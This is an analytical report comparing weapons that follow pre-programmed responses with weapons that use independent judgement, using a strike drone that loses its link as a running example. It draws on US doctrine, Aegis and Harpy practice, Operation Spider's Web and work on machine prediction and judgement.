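# Would armed forces build weapons that use their own judgement, or weapons that follow pre-set responses?

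## What a weapon decides, and the two designs compared

Since the Second World War, armed forces have used weapons that finish an attack without human help. Torpedoes that home on propeller noise and guns that shoot down incoming rockets do work that sailors and gunners once did by eye and hand. Most armed drones, however, stay in radio contact with an operator, who can redirect them or call off an attack. Jamming, distance or terrain can break that contact, which engineers call link loss.

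The drone's designers must decide in advance how its next action will be chosen. With a pre-programmed response, people choose an action before launch, and the weapon takes it when a stated condition arises. With independent judgement, the weapon itself chooses among targets or courses of action, without a person having specified the choice for that situation.

### From finding a target to striking it

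To carry out an attack, people or machines have to detect an object, track it, identify it, rank it against other possible targets, choose it for attack, pick the moment to fire, steer the munition and set off the warhead. Soldiers call this the kill chain. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, calls it the "detect-to-engage" sequence.

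Machines already perform most of these tasks. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot firing at an aircraft too far away to see, an engagement in which machines do nearly everything except choose which aircraft to attack. A computer finds and identifies the aircraft, usually from radar data, and the pilot never sees an image of it. The pilot decides whether to attack based on the computer's report and the aircraft's height, speed and identification signals. Some missiles lock onto the aircraft before launch. Others fly to a point in the sky, switch on their sensor and home in on whatever fits their parameters, so the pilot has to time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft is in the sensor's view when it switches on. After launch, the pilot may be unable to recall the missile.

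This division of labour is old. The German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Its American counterpart, the air-dropped Mk-24 "Fido", was first used in combat in May 1943. In both cases the crew had already found an enemy vessel, and the homing device corrected their aim. Software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen is now called terminal guidance.

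### Automatic, automated, autonomous

People use the word "autonomous" for several different properties, and Scharre and Horowitz separate three of them.

One is the complexity of the machine. An *automatic* device gives a simple mechanical response to its surroundings, as a tripwire or a toaster does. An *automated* one follows more elaborate rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some writers keep *autonomous* for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody could predict their behaviour by inspecting the code. These categories have no sharp boundaries, and two engineers may well label the same system differently.

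Another is the relation between the machine and the person in charge of it. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon waits for a person to approve each attack. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person can do neither, the human is *out of the loop*. Air and missile defences such as the American Patriot and the shipborne Aegis have modes with a human on the loop, because a barrage of missiles can arrive faster than a crew could approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences of this kind in 2015. The crew may be too slow to prevent a first mistaken shot, but they can prevent later ones. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April 2026 revision of American doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop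 and mentions future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

Both arrangements work only if the person can reach the weapon. Sailors aboard an Aegis ship can walk to the switch, but a drone's operator has only a communications link. When that link breaks, the operator is out of the loop, whatever the designers intended.

The last property is the task the machine performs, and Scharre and Horowitz think it matters most. A landmine and a toaster are about equally simple, and both work without a human in the loop, but the landmine kills people. Calling a whole weapon autonomous therefore means little unless one also says which of its tasks are autonomous.

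The definition in widest use singles out one task, the selection of targets. It comes from Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department revised it in 2023, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a further update. Under the directive an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2023 text no longer has the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, but its glossary still makes the operator a person. A weapon with a human on the loop counts as autonomous too, since it needs no approval to fire. (The directive does not in fact require a human in the loop, a common misreading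 that Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out to correct.)

The companion category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The meaning of "specific target group" was unclear for a decade, until the 2023 revision explained that the term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, regards this in *NOTEWORTHY* as the most significant clarification in the new text. An operator who selects a formation has chosen what to attack, whereas one who enters a model of tank has described a type of target and left the weapon to find examples.

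### Target decisions and mission decisions

"Select and engage" covers only part of what a person in control of a weapon decides. A *target decision* is the choice of which object or person to attack. A *mission decision* is the choice of whether to attack, abort, or pursue a different task.

People can make the mission decision and leave the choice of target to the weapon. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for enemy radars. The officer who launches a Harpy has made the mission decision, to attack radars in this area today, but does not know which radar it will hit. With a recent version of the American Tomahawk cruise missile, people keep both decisions even in flight, because a data link lets them give the missile a new target. None of the weapons described so far makes a mission decision of its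 own.

Saying that a weapon "decides" is shorthand. Scharre and Horowitz use the word only for people in their definitions, to avoid arguments about machine intelligence and free will. Nothing here depends on those arguments. In the sense that matters to a commander, a weapon makes a decision when its software settles something that no person has settled.

### A drone that loses its link

A hypothetical case can help compare the designs. A commander wants to keep a column of enemy vehicles from reaching a bridge. An operator finds the column on a road and sends a strike drone to attack it. Halfway there, the drone permanently loses its link to the operator. The column keeps moving, and other traffic may have joined the road. The drone's designers could have provided for any of five responses.

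| Response | What the drone does | Who makes the target decision | Who makes the mission decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to its launch point | Nobody, since there is no attack | People, before launch |
| Self-destruction | Destroys itself in flight | Nobody, since there is no attack | People, before launch |
| Fixed coordinates | Flies on to a place entered before launch and strikes there | People, before launch | People, before launch |
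| Area search | Searches a set area and attacks anything that matches a stored description | The weapon, within limits that people set | People, before launch |
| Judgement | Works out whether the attack still serves the commander's purpose, then attacks, aborts or takes up another task | Usually the weapon | The weapon |

Returning, self-destructing and flying to fixed coordinates are all pre-programmed responses. People chose each action and its trigger, and they could write down before launch what the drone would do. The outcome can still be bad, because a drone sent to fixed coordinates strikes where the operator expected the column to be. If the column has moved on, the drone hits an empty road or whoever is there now. Armed forces have long accepted that risk with cruise missiles, which can take several hours to arrive. The people who launch them judge beforehand what the target is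 and who is likely to be near it.

The last row, judgement, is the clear case of a weapon using its own judgement. Suppose the bridge has already collapsed, and the column has turned round and is driving away. An officer who saw this might well call off the strike and save the drone for something else. None of the other four responses could make the drone call off the strike for that reason, because nobody wrote a rule about collapsed bridges. To do so, the drone would need some representation of what the commander wanted and would have to compare it with what its sensors showed.

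Area search is disputed, but on one reading it is as pre-programmed as the first three, because people set the boundaries of the area, the length of the search and the description of the target. According to CNAS, the software compares the features of each object it detects with a library of approved targets, and does not attack if it finds no match. The sensor and program need be no more sophisticated than those of an ordinary homing missile, so on the scale of complexity such a weapon is automated and far from self-directing.

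On the other reading, the weapon has taken over the most important decision. The operator chose a column, but after the link breaks, the drone attacks a vehicle that fits a description, possibly one the operator never saw. CNAS classes weapons that search an area this way as autonomous, and so does the directive if the description covers a type of vehicle rather than one particular formation. Scharre and Sayler (2016) combine both readings in one sentence, describing an autonomous weapon as free to select its own targets over a wide area, according to parameters that people programmed in advance.

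In practice, the difference between the readings is mostly one of time and space. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the American HARM, a fast missile that also homes on radars. HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless somebody fires it at a radar they already know about. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search for a radar. Other weapons fall between these extremes. The British Brimstone missile picks out its own target vehicles, but only within a box that a person has drawn on the map, and The Cipher Brief cites it as evidence that the distinction is a matter of degree. The American CBU-105 bomb scatters 40 small munitions over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and each finds its own armoured vehicle.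 The Pentagon counts such a weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group of vehicles to attack.

The same holds for the drone. If the area is a short stretch of road around the column, and the search lasts a minute or two, the drone will very probably attack the vehicles that the operator had in mind. If the area is the whole valley and the search lasts an hour, the operator has no idea what it will attack. The software could be identical in both cases. (It matters too what the "stored description" consists of. People can read a list of radar frequencies. They cannot easily read a neural network trained on pictures of tanks, so they may be unsure what their own description covers.)

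Area search is best treated as a pre-programmed response that includes a target decision, because people have already set the mission and leave the weapon to choose the target. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, fielded in the early 1980s, flew a search pattern if it did not find its ship at the expected place. Classifying area search as independent judgement would mean that armed forces built such weapons more than forty years ago, and the only question left would be how many more they want. Under the pre-programmed classification, these weapons are little evidence of whether a general would accept a drone that could call off his attack.

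The directive's distinction also fails to match the one between the two designs when a weapon uses judgement about something other than its target. A drone might be allowed to strike only the column its operator chose, but to decide for itself whether to abandon the mission. The directive's wording would seem to make this drone semi-autonomous, although it exercises more judgement than a Harpy does. The official category is therefore a poor guide to how much judgement a commander has handed over to a weapon.

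Specialists have not settled these terms. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and wants the Pentagon's categories updated. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank, goes further and would count the targeting software itself as a weapon system, wherever it runs. On that view, a computer at headquarters could have made the target decision by picking out the column before the drone took off.

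### What armed forces have reason to build

The question is which of these responses armed forces have military reasons to build. They have such a reason if a response helps a commander achieve the aim, at a price and a risk of accident the commander can accept, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Whether the response is legal or right is a separate question. A drone that always returned home would raise few legal objections but might be worth very little in a war with heavy jamming.

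Law and ethics still matter where they change the military reasons, as they sometimes do. In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially when the search was wide or long. Suppliers can also object. The AI company Anthropic asked for contract terms to keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

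Armed forces also don't have to pick one response for every weapon. A single drone could store several of the five responses, and the commander could choose among them before each launch. Part of the question, then, is which responses a force would pay to include and how often commanders would select each one.

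## Pre-programmed responses: how they work and the case for them

A pre-programmed response consists of a condition, an action and a set of limits. The condition must be something the weapon can measure, such as thirty seconds without a radio signal. The limits, usually on time and area, stop the action when nobody is there to stop it. The designers of the drone on its way to the bridge might write, "If no signal arrives for thirty seconds, fly to these coordinates and strike, but turn back if the flight has lasted more than ten minutes or left this area."

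Weapons that work this way differ a good deal in how much the condition covers and in who writes it.

### Drones that lose their signal

Any uncrewed aircraft, armed or not, needs a lost-link procedure, because without one it may fly on until it crashes if it loses its control signal. Even hobbyists have them through ArduPilot, a free autopilot popular with people who build their own drones, which can follow a route entered in advance, hover in place and fall back on stored instructions when the signal fails, according to Scroll.media's *Spider's Web*.

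Deciding what a drone should do when it loses its communications link is harder if the drone is armed. Scharre told The Cipher Brief that a combat drone in this situation could fly home, strike fixed coordinates, keep taking pictures, shoot back at an attacker, or attack a new and threatening target that nobody had authorised. American policy forbids semi-autonomous weapons from doing the last of these. Even shooting back could be a fixed rule if people defined in advance what counts as an attack on the drone.

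### Aegis and the Phalanx

The most elaborate rules are in naval air defence. Aegis, the combat system of American destroyers and cruisers, connects the ship's missiles to a radar that can follow more than 100 objects at once. A computer called Command and Decision governs both, and sailors control it with if-then rules that the US Navy calls doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), written by a commander in that navy, lists what a statement can refer to: where an object is, how it is moving, whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water, who it belongs to, and how it answers an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). To take an invented example, a statement might tell the computer to launch a missile at an object if it is flying low over the sea, is approaching faster than any airliner flies, and does not answer the challenge.

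A statement also settles how much the computer does without a sailor. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, describes four settings.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a sailor does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the object on a screen | Works out the shot and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Works out more of the shot | Takes a deliberate step before the missile launches |
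| Auto-Special | Fires at any object that meets the conditions | Watches, and can intervene |

A crew can mix these settings, for example using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning. In a simulator, Scharre timed a manual shot at well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special launched the missile after a few seconds.

The crew starts writing these statements months before the ship sails. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the expected missions and the intelligence on the region, then proposes statements for the captain to approve. Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS Ramage, told Scharre that he kept one set for when there was time to examine each threat and another for attacks that would overwhelm his watch of ten or twelve people. He could turn on the whole second set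 with a single button. On reaching the region, the crew runs the statements against real traffic to see whether anything in the area would set them off. The Fire Inhibit Switch stays locked during these tests. No voltage can reach the launchers until someone inserts and turns its key, so a mistake in the statements cannot fire a missile.

Only the captain may activate doctrine statements, though he can use written orders to delegate that authority to the officer on watch. Galluch had sailed in the Gulf for months at a time with none active. Even in the Auto-Special demonstration, the officer kept a hand on the key, turned it for the shot, then immediately turned it back. Montgomery reports that the Navy normally requires a person's approval before each engagement. Sailors told her that the captain decides whether to use lethal force and that they do not trust the system enough to let it fire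 unprompted.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a ship's last defence against missiles that have got past everything else. It follows a simple rule. Once the crew has set it to automatic, it searches for, tracks and fires at fast objects heading for the ship by itself. The main limit on it is the gun's short range. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx with Aegis, Patriot and the Harpy as evidence that autonomy in weapons is about half a century old. It treats the technology, not the autonomy, as new. Aegis and Patriot run on deterministic if-then code, which always produces the same output from the same input, so people could in principle specify everything such a system will do.

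### The Harpy

The Harpy searches for a radar signal that matches its stored description and dives on the source. Its fuel limits how long it can search. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) considers what would happen if the weapon mistook a friendly or civilian radar for an enemy one. A HARM missile with the same fault would do harm only if the wrong radar lay in its narrow field of view during a flight of a few minutes. A Harpy is more likely to come across one because it searches a wide area for hours. Its operators can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

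The Harpy is less dangerous than its endurance suggests because it is a munition that cannot return. Forces therefore don't send it on patrol, and each one can hit at most one wrong target. Scharre compares it with a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and returns to base. With the same sensor and rule, that drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. A force might also send it to patrol a border during a crisis, where it could start the fighting by attacking something that matched its stored description.

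### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's domestic intelligence agency, the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), attacked Russian bomber bases with small explosive drones. It had hidden the drones in the roofs of wooden cabins, and Russian drivers, apparently unaware of them, had trucked the cabins to within a few kilometres of the airfields. The agency's own account, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, states that some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route "using AI", and that the warhead went off automatically on contact with a specific target. If so, these drones followed a lost-link procedure that ended in an attack.

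Outside analysts can confirm that the drones followed planned routes, but not that they used artificial intelligence. Janes, a defence-intelligence company, reports in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that the released footage shows ArduPilot software flying drones to points entered in advance, and judges that operators probably took over for the final approach. Scripps News describes the same sequence. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, found no evidence for the claim that the drones were fully autonomous. The drones in the videos flew at about 10 metres a second, although their frames could reach 40, and they took off at intervals. Both facts are consistent with pilots controlling them over a slow connection. An autonomous swarm would have done better to take off all at once, before the defenders could react.

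However, the footage was sent over the radio link, so it mostly shows drones whose link was working and is little evidence of what the disconnected ones did. The agency's account is the only first-hand testimony about those drones, and it may not be reliable in every detail. The agency claims hits on 41 aircraft, whereas Janes could confirm 12 destroyed and two damaged, with eight more possibly damaged.

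Overall, the plan seems to have relied on pilots. In *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the agency's head, Vasyl Maliuk, says that each drone had several types of communication and that his best operators had gathered at a control point to fly them. The planned route was a fallback. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) likewise reports that ArduPilot kept drones on course when their pilots temporarily lost the signal.

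If a disconnected drone flew to a known parking spot and exploded there, its response was a strike on fixed coordinates. Chatham House also cites reports that Ukrainians used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to find a bomber's weak spots. A drone that used such software to look for a bomber would have carried out a very short area search. In both cases people had chosen the bases and the type of aircraft beforehand, and parked bombers stay where they are, so the agency lost little by fixing the attack in advance. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) similarly concluded that learning software let drones of that time in general carry out pre-programmed and pre-trained tasks, but that people were still needed to adapt to the battlefield.

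### The case for fixing the response in advance

The argument for this design has five premises: people can test a fixed response, lawyers can review it, a named person wrote it, it only carries out a decision that political leaders have already taken, and it is cheap. The weapons above give some evidence on each.

The easiest argument to defend for pre-set responses is that they can be tested. Given the same inputs, deterministic code behaves in service as it did in the test, and Aegis crews can try out a rule in the waters where they may use it. They also have reason to think that a tested rule can do better than a person. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a gun battle with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on board. The crew confused the airliner with an Iranian fighter that had taken off from the same airport at about the same time.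 The airliner was on its usual route and was answering the IFF challenge, and *Army of None* argues that a system following well-written doctrine would not have fired. That is probably right about the computer, although a captain convinced that a fighter was attacking him could still have fired by hand.

Legal review works well when the rule is narrow. A lawyer can read a list of conditions and ask what in a given place would meet them. Maliuk could say publicly on the Security Service of Ukraine's site that military airfields and bombers were "absolutely legitimate targets" because his agency had picked them in advance. A lawyer can read a Harpy's rule just as easily, but a legal opinion on it covers much less of what will happen. Scharre points out that an officer who fires a HARM can consider whether this particular radar stands among houses, whereas an officer who launches a Harpy can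 judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable in general.

The premise about a named author fits Aegis almost perfectly, because the crew writes the doctrine statements, the captain approves and activates them, and any delegation is in writing. *Army of None* describes doctrine as a record of the captain's own intent. But the premise does not fit every fixed rule. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written years earlier, without the crews who used them. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* treats this as a problem for the military profession, since responsibility for choosing targets would pass from officers to programmers. Both kinds of rule have human authors, but a commander has much more reason to trust one that his own crew wrote recently for the waters where they are operating.

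In Spider's Web, weapons carried out a decision that leaders had already taken. The operation took 18 months to plan, and President Zelensky supervised it in person and, according to Maliuk, was in constant contact with the agency. A drone that lost its signal a kilometre from a bomber made no new decision by flying on. The extreme case is nuclear retaliation arranged in advance, for which the Soviet Union built its Perimeter system. But when a weapon is on patrol, leaders have not already taken the decision. They have approved only a rule about what to do if something happens, and a machine will determine whether it has happened.

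Low cost is the most doubtful of the five advantages. ArduPilot is free, but hardware costs now differ little between the two designs. Weaver, whose company develops low-cost autonomous drones, estimates that the electronics for a small attack drone cost roughly $200, and thinks the hardware he suspects Ukraine used could already support a fully autonomous attack. Any savings would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from simpler software that needs less testing.

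Even those savings are hard to find with Aegis. John Hawley, a psychologist who led the US Army's three-year inquiry into the Patriot accidents, told Scharre that the Navy had spent heavily on learning to use Aegis safely. Its crews also practise constantly, because their ships are always at sea. He doubted that the Army would ever match this, in part because it grades Patriot commanders on how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages demanding training. *Army of None* reported in 2018 that nothing like the Vincennes disaster had happened in nearly thirty years. But even these careful crews have accidents. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected.

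The premises about testing and authorship therefore conflict with the one about cost. Aegis doctrine is well tested and has a known author because a trained crew spends months on it. A volunteer who loads a route into a $500 drone spends only an afternoon, and the resulting rule is worse.

### Situations nobody foresaw

A pre-set response covers only the situations its designers thought of. Scharre calls automated systems brittle because they do exactly what their programmers wrote, even when anyone on the spot would see that it made no sense. Designers can miss a case that seems embarrassingly obvious afterwards. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Nobody had tested the software for the crossing, even though everyone involved knew about the date line.

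Testing every situation to close such gaps quickly becomes impossible as the number of conditions grows. Suppose a response depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the object is approaching and whether it answers the challenge. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A team that tested one a minute, day and night, would finish in 17 hours. With twenty conditions there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and the same team would need two years. Thirty would take it about 2,000 years. Real conditions produce even more combinations, because speed and bearing each have many possible values. In a 2015 report that Scharre quotes, the US Air Force's chief scientist likewise concluded that autonomous software has "simply too many possible states" to test them all.

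Defenders of fixed rules have a good answer, which is to make inaction the default. If the rule fires only when all ten conditions hold, it fires in one combination out of 1,024 and does nothing in the rest, including any its designers never imagined. A tester can check the firing case and the ten cases that differ from it in a single condition. If the code really is that simple, the tester can learn most of what there is to know about it from those eleven tests. American policy has a version of this default. Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems*, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or get further input from an operator.

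The answer is weaker in practice partly because the eleven tests assume that the weapon measures its conditions correctly. Montgomery notes that rough weather and a cluttered coastline can make a radar register objects that do not exist, or miss ones that do. A rule that requires a fast, low, silent object gives no protection when a false radar reading fits that description.

Rules also come in sets, so a captain with twenty doctrine statements that he can switch on or off separately has 2²⁰ possible configurations, the same million as before. Montgomery's interviews suggest that much of the crews' distrust of Aegis came from not understanding how the statements interact. Crews respond by using very few of the possible configurations. Galluch had grouped his statements into packages and tested how those in each package overlapped, so he never had to rely on an untested combination.

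"Abort when in doubt" is a sound rule for weapons that seek out targets, but a poor one for weapons that defend the people near them. If a strike drone holds its fire, it misses a target, which the commander can often accept. For a ship under attack, inaction may be the worst response available. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx, but the crew had not set it to automatic, and it never fired. Montgomery opens her paper with a similar but fictional case, in which a destroyer in the South China Sea sinks because its crew had locked the Fire Inhibit Switch, as peacetime practice required, and had less than five seconds to unlock it.

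### Orders that go stale

A rule can become wrong after a weapon is launched and before it arrives, because targets move, friendly troops advance, or governments sign ceasefires. Aegis doctrine also goes out of date, and Montgomery writes that crews should update it whenever the ship enters a new region, where the threats are different.

The usual reply is to limit how long the weapon operates and how large an area it covers. For moving targets, a shorter time also means a smaller area to search. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 2.25 kilometres of its last known position after four and a half minutes, the flight time of a HARM, which gives a circle of about 16 square kilometres. After two and a half hours, roughly what a Harpy can spend in the air, the radius is 75 kilometres and the circle covers more than 17,000 square kilometres. The area grows with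 the square of the time, so halving the delay leaves a quarter of the ground to search. Roads and rivers confine real vehicles, so the true figures are lower, but they grow in much the same way. A smaller area also contains fewer things that nobody planned for. Scharre thinks that some autonomous weapons could be lawful even with the technology of 2016 if their users restricted them in this way and kept them to places without civilians, such as the sea floor.

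These limits make the weapon less useful. Armed forces buy a Harpy because they do not know where the enemy's radars are. If they restrict it to five minutes and one hillside, it does the same job as a HARM missile, but more slowly. Tight limits are most damaging against targets that hide or move, and make no difference against those that stay put, such as the parked bombers attacked in Operation Spider's Web.

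### Enemies who learn the rule

An enemy who knows what triggers a weapon can avoid triggering it. A radar crew that suspects a Harpy is overhead can switch off its radar, though it loses its own view of the sky while the radar is off. An enemy can also trigger the weapon on purpose. Soon after German submarines began firing the Zaunkönig torpedo in 1943, Allied escort ships were towing noisemakers that drowned out their propellers, and the torpedoes homed on the noisemakers instead. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, because the attacker only has to know what the software does and needs no access to it. The Pentagon's directive accordingly calls for tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.

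Link loss is an especially hard condition to choose a pre-set response for, because the enemy can cause it at will. Having every drone fly home when it loses its signal is a cautious default that protects the force from its own mistakes, but it also lets the enemy stop any attack by jamming. If every drone instead flies on to fixed coordinates, jamming will not save a parked bomber, but a column of vehicles can escape by driving off the road.

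Defenders of pre-set responses reply that a force can keep its rules secret and change them often. Aegis crews already vary their rules to some extent without meaning to, because a destroyer in the Western Pacific may carry different doctrine statements from one in the Persian Gulf. A lost-link procedure will not stay secret for long, however, because an enemy can jam a few dozen drones and watch where they go.

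Pre-set responses stay effective for longer if they vary from drone to drone. Before launch, people could secretly set half the drones to return if jammed and half to continue. Jamming would then stop at most half the attack. The enemy could not tell which drones would turn back, but the commander could, because his staff had entered each drone's setting.

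## Independent judgement: what it is and when it is worth more than a fixed rule

A fixed rule works worst in situations its writers did not foresee. The alternative is to give the weapon a purpose and let it decide what to do when no rule fits. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the weapon has to decide for itself, how often it would be right, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Prediction and judgement

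A decision to attack involves both prediction and judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay define prediction as filling in missing information from available data, and judgement as specifying payoffs, meaning how good or bad each outcome would be. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning supplies only prediction and makes judgement more valuable.

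Suppose the drone on its way to the bridge has lost its link and detects a vehicle on the road. Its software predicts an 85% chance that the vehicle belongs to the enemy column. Whether 85% is enough to attack depends on how bad it would be to hit a farm truck instead, which the camera images can't show.

Suppose hitting an enemy vehicle has a value of 1, holding fire has a value of 0, and hitting the wrong vehicle has a value of −C. If the vehicle is an enemy with probability p, the average value of a strike is p − (1 − p)C, so a drone should attack only when p is greater than C/(1 + C). That threshold is 80% if a wrong strike is four times as bad as a right one is good, and 90% if it is nine times as bad. A drone that is 85% sure from the same picture should therefore attack in the first case and hold its fire in the second.

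People can often settle C and the other payoffs before launch. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that if people can define exactly when each action is right, one human judgement can cover a great many situations and a machine can do the rest. An Aegis captain makes this kind of judgement when he approves a doctrine statement. Judging in advance becomes impractical when the payoffs depend on details. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, so a developer could specify it once. With diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies so much between patients that a doctor has to judge each case. Similarly, C is higher for a truck outside a school than for the same truck in an empty field, and destroying an enemy truck an hour after a ceasefire may be worse than useless.

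They then combine the difficulty of the judgement with the quality of the data to work out where machines will do well.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| People can define the judgement in advance | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Machines are risky (targeting errors) |
| The judgement is difficult | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

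A strike on bombers parked at a known base is close to the top left. An area search for moving vehicles is at the top right, because the goal is clear but poor data may lead the weapon to fire on civilians or friendly troops. The collapsed bridge is at the bottom right, as are most situations in which a commander would want a disconnected drone to reassess its plan. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) extends the argument. It argues that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to hinder ambitious automation, and that military AI will mostly be used in orderly, institutional settings.

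This is a strong argument against replacing people who are available. It is much weaker once the drone has lost contact with them, because the drone must then act either on its own judgement or on a rule that people wrote without knowing what it would find. A machine could be a far worse judge than an officer and still do better than that rule.

Software may also be able to get round the distinction by treating the commander's judgement as one more piece of missing information and predicting what the commander would do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of a book that Goldfarb wrote with two other economists, gives the example of a self-driving car. Its designers can ask what a human driver would do if a truck pulled out in front, then search recorded driving for similar moments. But an army could learn little about how soldiers drive tanks from records of people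 driving Teslas, and the three economists think machine prediction suits familiar situations with plenty of data, but not unfamiliar ones.

Language models have since weakened this objection. They learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people want and why. Even without a recorded case of a collapsed bridge, a model could probably predict that a colonel who wanted to attack a bridge to keep a column from crossing it would no longer want the attack if the bridge had collapsed. It is harder to say what the model would predict if the column turned out to be carrying prisoners.

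It makes little difference to the commander whether the software reasons from a stated purpose or predicts what the commander would say. Either way, the software decides how much an outcome matters in a situation where no person had decided that. This is independent judgement as this report uses the term, even if Goldfarb and Lindsay would reserve the word "judgement" for people.

### Four questions about a weapon

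We can judge how much of a decision a weapon has taken over by asking who set its goal, who fixed its options, who decides that the condition for acting has been met, and whether the commander can foresee the range of outcomes. The table gives the answers for three kinds of weapon and, for comparison, a junior officer.

| | Who set the goal? | Who fixed the options? | Who decides that the condition holds? | Can the commander foresee the range of outcomes? |
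|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule triggered by a neural-network classifier | People | People | The network | The actions, yes; the objects it will hit, only partly |
| Seeker confined to a set area | People | People | The seeker, using a stored description | Yes, if the area and the time are small |
| Language-model agent with written orders | People, but the agent sets intermediate goals | Mostly the agent | The agent | Only within physical limits such as fuel |
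| Lieutenant under mission command | A superior officer | Mostly the lieutenant | The lieutenant | Roughly, from training and acquaintance |

A drone with a classifier is a hard case because its rule looks simple but depends on a neural network. People might program it to strike if it detects a tank inside a certain area on the map, and otherwise to fly home. They have chosen both actions, but the network determines what counts as a tank. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that such software may misclassify things unlike anything in its training data. Still, the network only supplies a label and does not weigh one outcome against another, and testers can measure its errors on thousands of labelled pictures. The drone is therefore still following a pre-programmed response, although nobody can fully interpret the condition that triggers it.

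A target-seeking missile can have a good deal of freedom without using judgement. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which recognises enemy warships by their radar, infrared and visual profiles and can find its own way around defences without supervision. The missile chooses its route and which ship to attack, but it cannot assess whether sinking that ship is still a good idea.

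A language-model agent can judge whether an attack still serves its purpose. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an agent as a model wrapped in tools, memory and planning loops. Such an agent might receive the order, "Stop the column from reaching the bridge, do not strike near houses, and turn back if the attack no longer serves its purpose." It would have to decide what counts as near, what the purpose was, and which of its many possible actions would serve it. If engineers limited it to two actions, strike and return, the outcomes would be much easier to foresee. The agent would still make the mission decision, because it alone would determine whether the attack served its purpose.

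The lieutenant's answers are almost the same as the agent's. They differ mainly on whether the commander can foresee what will happen, because the lieutenant's superior can draw on years of experience with lieutenants.

The two designs therefore differ in degree, and no single step turns a rule into a judgement. A designer can move from the tank classifier to the agent gradually, by building systems that recognise first a tank, then a tank that is fighting, then a tank worth destroying, and finally an attack worth continuing.

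At some point, though, a weapon's conditions become ones that informed people can disagree about. Anyone who later learns the facts can check whether there was "a tank inside this box", but two competent officers who know all the facts may disagree about whether "the attack no longer serves its purpose". A force can therefore measure how reliable a fixed rule is by comparing its results with known correct answers, even when the rule contains a network that nobody can interpret. To measure how reliable a weapon's judgement is, the force first has to agree on whose judgement is correct.

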